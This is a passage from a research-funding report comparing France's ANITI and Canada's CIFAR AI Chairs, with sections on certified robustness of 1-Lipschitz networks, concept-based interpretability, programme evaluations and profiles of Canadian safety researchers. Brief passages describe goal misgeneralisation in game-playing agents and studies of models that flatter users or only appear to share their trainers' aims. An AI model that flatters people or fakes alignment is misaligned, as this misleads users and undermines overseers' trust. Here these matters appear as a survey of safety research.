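| Jean-Bernard Lasserre | Polynomial optimisation for machine learning | Robustness | Part of the work |
| Thomas Serre | Reverse-engineering the brain | Interpretability | Part of the work |
| Leila Amgoud | Argumentation and persuasion | Explanation | Part of the work |
| Fabrice Gamboa | AI for physical models | Fairness | Outside |
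| Jean-François Bonnefon | Moral AI | Ethics | Outside |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Law, accountability and social trust in AI | Law | Outside |

The other 15 chairs are on subjects such as air traffic, walking robots, game theory and competition between AI companies. A few are borderline, including Louise Travé-Massuyès's chair on diagnosing faults.

Three of ANITI's 24 chairs is 12.5%, and six is 25%. The shares for the Humboldt Professorships for AI were 16% and 26%, even though that programme had no safety theme. ANITI put nine chairs under certifiable AI, but several of them study the mathematics of optimisation, which is useful for training any model.

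Marques-Silva is the clearest case of recruitment. He was in Lisbon when he, Ignatiev and Narodytska wrote *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019). Their method uses logic to find a set of facts that guarantees a model's answer. If a bank's model rejects an applicant, the explanation might be her income and debts, meaning the model would reject anyone with the same income and debts, whatever else was on the form. Marques-Silva continued this research in Toulouse and has since moved to Lleida in Spain.

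Pagetti works at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin, Garion and Pagetti proposed a way to prove that an aircraft stays safe when neural networks choose its manoeuvres. Their method calculates a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach and checks that it includes no collision. Platzer's group in Karlsruhe later worked on the same kind of problem.

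Loubes and Gamboa had published on fairness before their chairs began. Their 2019 paper with Gordaliza and del Barrio, *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory*, proposes a way to adjust data so that a model can't easily tell which group a person belongs to. Amgoud's contribution is more abstract. Her 2022 paper with Ben-Naim, *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, sets out conditions that any good explanation should meet.

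### A network that cannot overreact

Several Toulouse papers are about 1-Lipschitz networks, in which a small change to an image can never cause a large change in the scores for each category. If *f*(*x*) is the list of scores for an image *x*, then for any two images *x* and *z*

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *z*‖.

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each pair of numbers. The inequality means the scores can never move further than the image did.

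Researchers build this limit into every layer. Most layers multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, and researchers make that matrix orthogonal so that it can rotate or reflect the list but not stretch it. The network also needs steps between these layers that aren't matrix multiplications. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use a step that sorts the numbers in pairs, which can't push two lists further apart. If no step can enlarge the difference between two lists, the whole network can't either.

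For an ordinary network, calculating the exact limit takes far too long. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers is feasible, but the result is usually much too high. For 20 layers that might each double a difference, the product is more than a million. Lasserre, Chen, Magron and Pauwels found tighter limits for ordinary networks in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020).

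The guarantee for an image follows from the gap between its two highest scores. Suppose "runway" leads "road" by 0.6. To change the answer, an attacker has to close this gap, and the shortest way is to lower "runway" by 0.3 and raise "road" by 0.3. The scores then move by

√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42.

Since the scores can't change by more than the image does, any change to the image smaller than 0.42 leaves the answer the same. The calculation takes almost no time, and the guarantee also holds against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

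An earlier Toulouse paper, *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020), limited how much each score could change separately, instead of limiting the whole list together. A change to the image could then lower the "runway" score and raise the "road" score, each by as much as the size of the change, so a lead of 0.6 guarantees the answer only against changes smaller than 0.3. This guarantee isn't directly comparable with the later method's, because the same network would produce different leads under the two designs.

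### What the guarantee costs

Many researchers believed that such a strict limit must make a network less accurate. Béthune and colleagues showed that it need not when the task is sorting things into categories. Dividing all the scores of any ordinary network by a large enough number makes the network 1-Lipschitz and leaves its answers unchanged. But it also shrinks the lead. If the scores are 9 and 7, dividing by 1,000 cuts the lead from 2 to 0.002, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

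The trade-off is therefore between accuracy and large leads, and the training objective sets the balance. Béthune and colleagues adjusted one setting of that objective and reached 88.2% accuracy with a small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Hein's group in Tübingen also used.

The latest results are in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster way to build orthogonal layers for image networks. In the largest speed test, training took 13% longer than for an ordinary network, compared with about 100% longer using an older method. The speedup made it practical to train orthogonal networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

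| Photographs | Version of the network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tuned for accuracy | 91.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tuned for robustness | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tuned for robustness, with extra training data | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet | Tuned for accuracy | 68.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Tuned for robustness | 42.1% | 26.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly with a guarantee of at least 36/255, or about 0.14, when colour values run from 0 to 1. An image needs a lead of about 0.2 to get this guarantee. The true robust accuracy may be higher, since an image without a guarantee may still withstand every attack. Testing by attack, as in Tübingen, can overestimate robust accuracy.

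Boissin and colleagues cite a competing method with better results than these, reaching 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on ImageNet, both with extra data.

A change of 0.14 is also very small. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would reach that limit by shifting a single colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or every value by about two-thirds of a step. The Tübingen test allows a shift of eight steps everywhere, a change about 12 times as large. Fog, glare or dirt on a camera would alter an image far more than either. A certificate of this size could be part of the evidence for a runway detector, but it would not cover landing in bad weather.

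### From an attack to an explanation

The same networks offer a way to explain their answers. Suppose a network gives a face a positive score if it has a moustache and a negative score if it doesn't. Starting with a face that has a moustache, one can repeatedly make the small change to the image that lowers the score fastest, until the score reaches zero. With an ordinary network, the result usually looks like the original photograph with some faint noise, which fools the network but doesn't help a person understand its answer.

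Serrurier and colleagues trained their networks to keep the two groups of images as far apart as possible. An image then has to change visibly to cross from one group to the other. The moustache, for example, should start to fade. The altered image is an explanation because it shows what would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity photographs. They reported that the altered images were visibly between the two categories, but this was partly their own judgement. A follow-up paper, *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022), used numerical measures and compared the parts of an image that mattered most to the network with the parts people had marked as important. The match on ImageNet was closer than for ordinary networks.

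Serre, who is based at Brown University in the United States, took part in a different line of work. Fel, Picard and colleagues, including Serre, presented a method for extracting concepts from image models in *CRAFT* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. Cut many small patches out of images that the model puts in the same category, such as "wolf".
2. Record the model's internal activity for each patch as a row of numbers in a table *A*.
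3. Find two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, with no negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to *A*. Each row of *W* is a concept, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch. One patch might be mostly "snow" with a little "fur".
4. Vary the amount of each concept and see how much the model's answer changes.

A person can then name a concept by looking at the patches where it is strongest. If "snow" matters more than "fur", the model has probably learned to recognise the background.

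Fel and colleagues tested whether this helps people understand a model. Participants saw explanations for some images and then had to predict the model's answers for new ones. The method did significantly better than earlier ones in two of three scenarios. This test is more demanding than asking people whether an explanation looks convincing, since a convincing explanation can be wrong.

### The second phase

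ANITI became an IA Cluster in 2024, with €20 million from the state. In May the university put the total budget at €70 million. By November, Gratton and Redon were planning for €90 million, including targets of €30 million from companies and €10 million from the region.

The university announced 19 new chairs, each lasting four years. ANITI received 51 proposals and gives the number of winners as 18 on its website, but its own breakdown adds up to 19:

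- eight chairs for individual researchers;
- three "synergy" chairs, which up to four researchers share;
- six industrial chairs, for which companies are expected to provide substantial funding;
- two chairs to attract researchers from abroad.

Gratton and Redon give the themes of every chair except the two international ones. Of these chairs, only the one on robustness and the one on certification clearly belong in the broad count, and both are industrial. Others, such as those on anomalies and argumentation in language models, are borderline. One synergy chair covers bias and the law.

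François Bachoc's individual chair was about measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are, which an engineer needs to know before relying on them. It came with €350,000, according to his *Uncertainty Quantification for Physical and Artificial Intelligence systems*. He moved to the University of Lille in 2025, less than two years into the chair, so the project ended early and became part of a larger ANITI chair on trust and responsibility.

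ANR's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt IA Cluster*, the call for the national cluster funding competition, lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley as one of the two chairs of the international jury. Russell is among the best-known computer scientists warning about the risks of advanced AI. The selection criteria covered research quality, training, industry links and finance, but not safety.

### Confiance.ai

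The state also funded certifiable AI directly, through the innovation challenge it launched in July 2018. The challenge paid for Confiance.ai, a programme that developed software tools for companies using AI in critical systems. The same challenge supported French participation in writing AI standards and a project on the safety of self-driving vehicles.

According to the Cour des comptes, Confiance.ai put more than a hundred software components online, at various stages of maturity, and published a white paper in October 2022. The number of components is a poor measure of their value, because a tool that an aircraft maker uses every day counts the same as an unfinished prototype. The auditors did not report how many companies had adopted any of them.

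The auditors also found that momentum faded when the coordinators left, and that officials then kept poor track of the money and the results. The criticism covers two innovation challenges, one on certifiable AI and one on medical diagnosis, so it isn't clear how badly Confiance.ai itself suffered. Still, it points to a weakness of targeted programmes. A challenge with one director may depend heavily on that person, while a professor with a permanent post can carry on after a programme ends.

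Such tools were evidently needed. In a separate scheme, companies and public bodies set AI problems for others to solve but adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. The Cour attributed this to a lack of rigorous checks on whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use.

### Who set the agenda

ActuIA's *Toulouse scales up with the ANITI AI Cluster* describes DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) as a joint project with Quebec. The French side is based at IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology institute where company engineers work alongside academics.

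The dates suggest that DEEL mattered more than the chairs for the work on 1-Lipschitz networks. Serrurier and colleagues published their method in June 2020, and the state signed its funding agreements with the 3IA institutes that summer, so the research almost certainly began before most of ANITI's money arrived. Two of that paper's six authors worked at IRT Saint Exupéry, and one, Loubes, held a chair. The 2021 paper also had six authors. Three worked at IRT Saint Exupéry and none held a chair, though the group thanked Loubes for useful discussions.

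ANITI helped pay for the 2021 paper, and its cluster grant helped pay for the 2025 one. Both papers also acknowledge DEEL, so they would probably have appeared in some form without the chairs, perhaps later or with fewer doctoral students. IRT Saint Exupéry also receives state money, through a different programme, so this was not simply private research.

ANITI drew up the call for proposals for its newer chairs with its academic and industrial partners, and candidates could meet the companies eight weeks before the deadline. The university wants eight new research programmes to build on the way DEEL worked. In a later call, for researchers willing to move to Toulouse, the subject of the chairs is trustworthy AI, according to ANITI. These chairs are closer to targeted grants than most French ones.

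Most likely, aircraft makers needed certifiable AI, DEEL turned this need into a research project, and ANITI then gave the subject more people and money. The chairs probably made more difference to interpretability, although Marques-Silva and Serre had both started their research elsewhere. Marques-Silva came from logic and Serre from the study of vision, and neither depended on the aircraft industry for his ideas.

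### Language models and alignment

By late 2024, ANITI had extended its programme to general-purpose models. Gratton and Redon warned that even the best systems made factual errors 20% of the time, and asked what this meant for uses that affect people's safety. One of the new programmes covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), reasoning, explanation and ways of auditing language models for bias.

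Some of the older methods also apply to language models. In *COCKATIEL* (2023), Jourdan, Picard, Loubes and colleagues adapted concept extraction to models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Researchers at AI companies use a related technique, the sparse autoencoder, to look for concepts inside much larger language models. This overlap supports the broad count, at least for interpretability.

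The guarantees for images are harder to transfer to language models. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that the standard attention layer, a central part of most such models, has no overall limit on how much it can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Researchers can design layers that have a limit, but a small change to a text often should change the answer. For example, if a pilot asks an assistant what to do when the engine is on fire, adding the word "not" should change the answer a lot.

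Alignment is not among the themes listed for the new chairs. The programme on hallucinations comes closest, because a model that gives false answers isn't doing what its users want. But a model can give false answers just because its training data lacked the correct ones, and better data may be enough to fix that.

Bonnefon's chair on moral AI touches on the related question of what people want machines to do. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They found some widely shared preferences, such as sparing more lives rather than fewer, but also large differences between cultures. A developer could use such results to decide which goals to give a machine, but not to make sure that it pursues those goals.

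## The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs: design, growth and official evaluations

Canada had 143 AI chair holders in May 2026, all free to choose their own research subjects. The federal government has evaluated the programme twice. In the second evaluation, it named AI safety as an example of a subject that holders could take up quickly because their funding was flexible, but it did not count how many had done so. Neither evaluation includes a measure of safety research.

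### How the chairs work

Every chair holder belongs to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. The institute nominates a researcher and CIFAR approves the nomination, according to an evaluation by the federal industry department, ISED (2022). The award lasts five years, and CIFAR can renew it. Holders do not have to work near their institute. Some professors at the University of British Columbia hold chairs through Amii and others through Vector, so both institutes' priorities affect research in Vancouver.

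Holders can spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administration and minor equipment. At one institute, 42% of the spending between January 2019 and March 2021 went to students' pay and training, and 40% to salary supplements. A supplement may persuade a professor to stay, but it is mainly students who increase the amount of research a group can do.

"Minor equipment" would not include the computers needed to study large AI models. In 2021 the government set aside 40 million Canadian dollars to give researchers at the institutes more computing capacity. Most of this expansion ran one to two years late, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). A chair holder was free to study the safety of large language models in 2023, but may have struggled to get enough computing time.

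Holders can also work for companies. Of the 128 holders listed in CIFAR's *AICan* (2023), 22 had a second post at a company, ten of them at Google DeepMind. This probably helps keep professors in universities, since they can earn a company salary without resigning, but it leaves them less time for university research.

### Budgets and numbers

The first phase of Canada's AI strategy cost $125 million, including $86.5 million for the chairs. For the second phase, from 2021 to 2031, the government budgeted $443.8 million, including $162.2 million for CIFAR to attract and keep researchers. The average annual budget for researchers did not grow. It was about $17 million for the chairs alone over the five years of the first phase, and about $16 million for the chairs and related programmes in the second. The largest share of the second-phase budget, $185 million, was for helping companies use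 and sell AI.

CIFAR named the first 29 chair holders in 2018 and another 17 in April 2019 (Galang, 2019, *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*). The table shows the number of active chairs. The 2026 figure comes from CIFAR and the others come from the two evaluations.

| Year | Active chairs |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 43 |
| 2019–20 | 80 |
| 2020–21 | 105 |
| 2021–22 | 113 |
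| 2022–23 | 121 |
| 2023–24 | 129 |
| May 2026 | 143 |

The programme grew mostly before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Unless many of the early chairholders have since left, much of the group's current work on language model safety must come from people who changed subject after winning a chair.

Of the 105 holders in March 2021, ISED classed 55 as recruited and 50 as retained. CIFAR (2022) likewise reported that half of the holders were international, compared with 8% at the French 3IA institutes. ISED's "retained" label means only that a holder was already in Canada, not that they would otherwise have left.

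A chair also does not guarantee that its holder will stay. In October 2023, CIFAR still listed Angela Schoellig, who works on safe robot learning, at the University of Toronto, although she already held a Humboldt Professorship in Munich. Canada and Germany were both listing her as an AI professor, so adding up national totals would count some people twice.

In May 2026 CIFAR allocated the last $24 million of its second-phase money to 42 chairs (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). That is an average of about $570,000 per chair over five years, or $114,000 a year. If holders divide it as the institute in the first evaluation did, they would spend about $48,000 a year on students, which might pay for one or two at a time.

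*Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 22 new holders and 20 renewals. Amii nominated 20 of the 22 new holders. Its chief executive had said the previous August that the institute was looking for people from outside computer science who could bring AI to their own fields, and the new holders include a biologist and a cognitive scientist. Even if holders are free to choose their subjects, an institute can shape a whole batch by deciding whom to nominate.

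CIFAR renewed the chairs of David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety, and Jeff Clune, who had recently co-founded a company trying to build self-improving AI. Both are excellent AI researchers by the programme's standards, and CIFAR isn't meant to choose between researchers' aims when it awards open chairs.

### The two evaluations

ISED funds the programme, and its own staff carried out both evaluations, using documents, programme data, interviews, case studies and surveys.

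| | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | April 2016 to March 2021 | November 2020 to March 2025 |
| Interviews | 31 | 38 |
| Case studies | 5 | 4 |
| Chair holders who answered the survey | 52 | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Had considered a post abroad | 75% | 61% |

The first evaluation also covered CIFAR's older research programmes, in subjects such as genetics and quantum materials. Its overall response rate was 30%, but ISED did not publish a separate rate for chair holders.

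The second evaluation's cover is dated January 2025, but the published version must be later because it covers the period up to 31 March 2025 and includes results for the financial year that ended that day. The cover date may be a misprint for January 2026.

In the first evaluation, ISED warned that many interviewees ran the programme or benefited from it, so their answers might be too favourable. The second evaluation lists only two limitations: many projects were still at an early stage, and other federal programmes made it hard to isolate the strategy's effects. But it had the same risk of favourable answers, because 15 of its 38 interviewees were chair holders or members of the strategy's scientific advisory committee, and 14 were managers or board members of organisations the strategy funded.

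### Would the research have happened anyway?

In the second survey, 42% of chair holders said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. About half said it would have gone ahead, but its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. This is the closest either evaluation comes to measuring additionality for the chairs.

The 42% is about 30 of the 72 holders who replied. The share among all 120 holders could be anywhere from 25% to 65%, depending on how the 48 who did not reply would have answered. Holders who were pleased with the programme may have been more likely to reply, which would put the true share below 42%.

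It's also unclear what respondents meant by "their research". They were professors, and most of them probably had other grants. In the first survey, 43 of 51 chair holders also had money from Canada's federal research councils. Few would have stopped research altogether without a chair. They more likely meant that particular projects would not have gone ahead, in which case they might have spent the time on something else. For example, a professor who used her chair to start a project on interpretability might otherwise have written the same number of papers on image recognition. The chair would then have added to safety research without adding to AI research as a whole. A chair could just as easily have drawn a professor away from safety research.

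Respondents had a reason to exaggerate, because they were answering questions from the department that paid for their chairs while the programme's future funding was uncertain. But when members of CIFAR's older programmes answered a similar question in the first survey, only 24% said their research would not have occurred without CIFAR. A lower figure makes sense for those programmes, because CIFAR's main role in them is to bring researchers together, so fewer members would depend on its money. This suggests that the answers contain some information, even if 42% is too high.

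ISED did not survey a comparison group, such as professors without chairs at the same universities, so it can't separate the effect of the chairs from changes throughout the field.

### Influence on the direction of research

In the survey, 65% of chair holders also said that taking part in CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced their research direction. This finding concerns contacts more than money. When asked what was most useful about the programme, 85% chose the freedom to recruit researchers and students, 79% contact with the institutes and 77% contact with other chair holders.

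Such contacts could plausibly lead people into safety research. A machine-learning theorist might hear a colleague at Mila describe an unsolved alignment problem and start working on it. But ISED did not report which subjects people had moved towards or away from. If one holder moved from image recognition to robustness and another from robustness to drug discovery, both would report a change of direction, but the amount of safety research might be unchanged.

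The closest thing to a breakdown by subject is a question about how others had used the research. The most common answers were changes to university courses (55%) and indirect transfer of knowledge to commercial products (53%). Respondents also cited uses in health care (39%), the environment (17%) and security (9%). ISED did not report a category for safety, and "security" could mean anything from protecting a model against attack to detecting fraud.

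### AI safety as a "quick pivot"

ISED's list of the chairs' strengths, drawn from the interviews, includes dependable, flexible funding over five years. ISED says this funding lets holders explore new topics and make "quick pivots", and gives AI safety as its example. This supports the idea that an open chair can lead to safety research by letting its holder change subject.

But the remark is only an example in brackets, and ISED did not report how many interviewees made the point or whether they were describing their own work. The evaluation's glossary also defines AI safety very broadly, as practices that make AI benefit humanity and minimise potential harm. A project to make a medical model fairer to women would fit this definition, but it would not belong even in the broad count.

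The pandemic provides better evidence of quick changes. In the first evaluation, ISED reported that nearly a quarter of CIFAR's researchers, including those in its older programmes, had turned their research towards COVID-19. Flexible funding must have made this easier, but CIFAR was also offering special grants for COVID-19 work at the time. Safety research presents the same problem, because CIFAR now runs a separate research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2024. If a chair holder with a safety grant starts working on alignment, it may be impossible to tell whether the chair or the grant led to the change.

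### What the government measures

None of the performance indicators in either evaluation measures safety research. For the second phase, ISED had targets for the number of chairs, students, publications, research teams and partnerships, and for Canada's place in international rankings. The institutes produced between 1,164 and 1,402 peer-reviewed publications a year, against a target of 550. Chair holders supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, against a target of 160.

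The closest indicator is the number of joint projects on the effects of AI on society. The target of two a year was easy to meet, and the institutes reported between 14 and 25. Some of these projects may have dealt with the risks of advanced AI, but the indicator covers any social effect.

ISED could have reported chair holders' research subjects, just as it reported that 61% of them belonged to under-represented groups. One person could probably have sorted the 129 publication lists into broad categories in a few weeks. Nobody did, probably because evaluators normally test a programme against its aims, which in this case were to attract researchers, train students and strengthen the economy.

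### A smaller share of the world's elite researchers

The programme has a mixed record even against its own goals. In 2019 the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, estimated that Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5%), second only to the United States. By 2022 Canada's share had dropped to 3% and its rank to sixth. ISED says that Canada kept adding AI researchers, but that other countries added them faster. CIFAR was still quoting the 10% figure in October 2023.

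The number of active chairs grew from 43 to 113 between the financial years 2018–19 and 2021–22, so Canada's share of the top 0.5% of the field was falling while it was appointing chairs quickly. This doesn't show that chair holders were leaving. Membership of the top 0.5% depends on rank, so a professor in Toronto can drop out without moving or publishing less if enough people elsewhere overtake her. The group is also small enough for a few moves to change a country's share.

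The fall counts against any claim that the chairs preserved Canada's lead. They may have made the fall smaller, but nobody has estimated what would have happened without them. CIFAR now describes the chairholders as the third-highest-impact AI research cluster in the world, but it selected them for their research records, so they would probably rank highly even without the awards.

The survey is also a weak measure of retention. The 61% who had considered similar positions abroad include people whom Canada recruited from other countries, for whom a job outside Canada was the obvious alternative. Considering a position also doesn't mean having an offer. Another 19% said they had considered only the CIFAR position. In the first survey, 75% had considered going abroad, but with so few respondents the difference could be chance.

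Canada may also be losing the people chair holders train. Galang cited a report by Element AI, a Montreal company, that found 45% of AI researchers left Canada after finishing their doctorates. If a chair funds a student to learn interpretability in Edmonton and she then takes a job in San Francisco, the programme has still helped safety research, but not at a Canadian university.

### The 2026 strategy

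In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for another $186 million to extend the programme to 2036. They warned that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more AI researchers. The government answered with a new national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises to increase the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200", a plan CIFAR welcomed in its *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). The figure of 130 was out of date, because CIFAR had announced a total of 143 two weeks earlier. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reported about 70 additional posts, which fits the government's figure, while University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* counted from 143, which leaves about 57. At the average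 award of May 2026, 57 chairs would cost about $33 million for one five-year term, and 70 about $40 million.

The government did not say how much it would spend on the chairs. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put total funding for the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute at more than $200 million. The published plan accounts for $180 million of that: $130 million to help the institutes turn research into businesses and $50 million for the safety institute.

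The new chairs still have no condition on their subject. But the government's reasons for funding them have changed a little since 2017, when the budget passage on AI didn't mention safety. It now argues that Canada needs people who can build advanced models, "evaluate their safety", develop commercial uses and train students. It also promises to support research on Canadian models designed to be safe. An institute could cite these passages to support nominating a safety researcher, but it could also cite others to support a specialist in crop forecasting.

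The $50 million for the safety institute is a more direct commitment. It would pay for nearly 90 chairs at the May 2026 average per chair, but it also has to cover tracking new risks and testing AI models.

Appointments have resumed since the strategy came out. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reports that CIFAR has named six more holders, including AJung Moon, who develops ways to test whether robots are safe before anyone uses them. The University of British Columbia announced another chair in October, in UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026).

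## How Canadian chair holders came to work on safety

At least four of Canada's 143 AI chair holders work mainly on alignment or the risks of advanced AI. David Krueger already worked on these subjects when he won his chair. Yoshua Bengio, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse switched to them while holding chairs, but this was around 2023, when language models were improving quickly, and two of them took jobs at the AI company Anthropic. Since 2025 the government has also funded safety research directly, and 17 of the first 24 projects included someone who already held a chair.

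### Eight careers

The third column of the table uses the broad count.

| Holder | Chair | First substantial safety research | Other employers and funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | 2025 | 2018 | Cambridge, UK AI Security Institute |
| Gillian Hadfield | 2022 | 2019 | OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Johns Hopkins |
| Zhijing Jin | 2025 | 2024 | Max Planck Institute in Tübingen |
| David Duvenaud | 2021, renewed 2026 | 2019, alignment from 2023 | Anthropic |
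| Roger Grosse | 2017, renewed 2023 | 2022 | Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023 | 2023 | Private donors |
| Nicolas Papernot | 2019, renewed 2025 | 2016 | Google, Schmidt Sciences |
| Gauthier Gidel | 2020, renewed 2025 | 2020 | DeepMind and Element AI, before the chair |

Krueger, Hadfield and Jin worked on safety before they won their chairs. Duvenaud, Grosse and Bengio turned to it later, and Papernot and Gidel have studied attacks on AI models throughout.

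### Krueger and the coin at the end of the level

CIFAR's profile, *David Krueger*, describes his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He did his doctorate in Montreal and returned to join the Université de Montréal after working as an assistant professor at Cambridge and a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He may have arrived before CIFAR announced his chair in October 2025. But a university can mention the prospect of a chair when it hires someone, so the dates don't show whether the programme helped to attract him.

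One of his main subjects is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, including Krueger, demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a video game in which a character runs to the right, jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

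The researchers then moved the coin. The program still jumped over the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. On every training level, a reward for reaching that end would have equaled the actual reward for touching the coin. Training therefore gave the program no reason to learn one goal over the other, and more training on the same kind of level would not have helped.

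In another game, the program had to collect keys to open chests. It trained on levels with more chests than keys, so every key was useful. On levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the program missed it much less often. A game designer can fix the problem this way, but only after working out which two goals the program might confuse. Nobody has a complete list of such goals for a language model trained on human approval of its answers.

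Krueger was at Cambridge when this paper came out, three years before he won the chair, so the Canadian programme did not fund it. CIFAR still lists it among his five relevant publications, all of which predate his appointment. Measuring the programme by the papers on its chair holders' pages would therefore credit it with work that others funded.

### Hadfield and Jin

Hadfield is a lawyer and economist. CIFAR named her one of eight new chair holders in October 2022, and she was the first social scientist at the Vector Institute to become one, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director Gillian Hadfield named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. She had already written about alignment in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), where she and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared a machine's stated goal to a contract. No contract covers every situation, so courts and social norms fill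 the gaps. The two argued that an AI system would need something similar, because its designers can't foresee every situation either.

Hadfield had other support for this work. Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* lists her as a policy adviser to OpenAI, an affiliate of an alignment centre at Berkeley and a 2023 fellow of its programme. The chair may have kept her in Toronto for a time, but she has since moved to Johns Hopkins University in the United States. CIFAR still listed her as a chair holder in November 2025 but no longer did in July 2026.

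Jin is harder to classify. When CIFAR appointed her in October 2025, she described her subject as cause and effect in language processing, and her main project as an AI agent that does scientific research. In her answers in Brooks (2025), *Advancing AI research in Canada*, she mentioned safety as one use of her simulations of groups of AI agents. But she had already co-written *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), in which language models shared a limited resource such as a stock of fish. Most of the models used up the resource, and even the best one avoided this in fewer than 54% of the runs. These results bear on how AI agents behave together, which became the subject of her first alignment grant four months after her appointment.

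### Duvenaud's change of subject

Duvenaud's publication list is consistent with his chair having helped him move into safety research. When he won the chair in January 2021, his university described his work as building deep probabilistic models, which are neural networks that also estimate how uncertain they are. His CV lists seven refereed papers for 2021 and 2022, none on safety. Of the nine since then, five are on alignment or the risks of advanced AI. The change is less abrupt if safety is counted broadly enough to include explaining models' predictions, on which he published two papers in 2019 and 2020.

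The first of the five is *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published in July 2023. It proposes ways for a company to prove to an inspector which data it used to train a model. Such proof would help enforce a treaty or a law. Duvenaud had started at Anthropic only a month before the paper came out, so he had probably turned to safety before the company hired him.

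Duvenaud stayed at Anthropic until October 2024 and led a team of five that built tests for the company's safety commitments. Several of his best-known safety papers come from this period, including studies of models that flatter users and models that only appear to share their trainers' aims. He held a chair throughout, but Anthropic paid him and supplied the models, so the company contributed much more to this research than the Canadian government did.

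After he returned to Toronto, he joined Krueger and four others in writing *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), with Kulveit as first author. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems could fill all these roles, that need would disappear, and people might lose their influence even if no AI system rebelled. The paper also argues that voters could not rely on new laws to protect themselves, because the same process would weaken the institutions that make and enforce laws, and competition would punish any country that held back. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how completely AI will replace human labour.

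The chair fits this paper better. It brought Duvenaud $750,000 in 2021 and again in 2026, more than any other award on his list. The Schwartz Reisman Institute gave him another $500,000 in 2024. A paper of this kind costs little apart from its authors' time. Duvenaud returned to a university after 16 months at a company that could have paid him far more. The chair was probably one reason, along with a permanent post, but he has not said how much it mattered.

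### Grosse and the sources of a model's answers

CIFAR dates Grosse's chair to 2017, though it didn't announce its first 29 chair holders until December 2018. They shared $30 million, an average of just over $1 million each, which is nearly twice the average award in 2026. At the announcement, Grosse praised the "freedom of thought to go in new directions" (Mann 2018, *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*).

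At the time, he studied how neural networks learn and how to train them faster. He now applies this knowledge to alignment, for example in his research on influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example affected a model's answer. Measuring this directly would mean removing the example and retraining the model, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

The method instead asks what would happen if the example counted slightly more. Let *θ* be the model's internal numbers, *L*(*z*, *θ*) its error on the training example *z*, and *f*(*θ*) the quantity of interest, such as the probability of a particular answer. The influence of *z* is

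−∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The last term is the direction in which *z* pushes the model, and the first is the direction that changes the answer. The table *H* records how sharply the average error curves in every direction, which determines how far the model moves when pushed.

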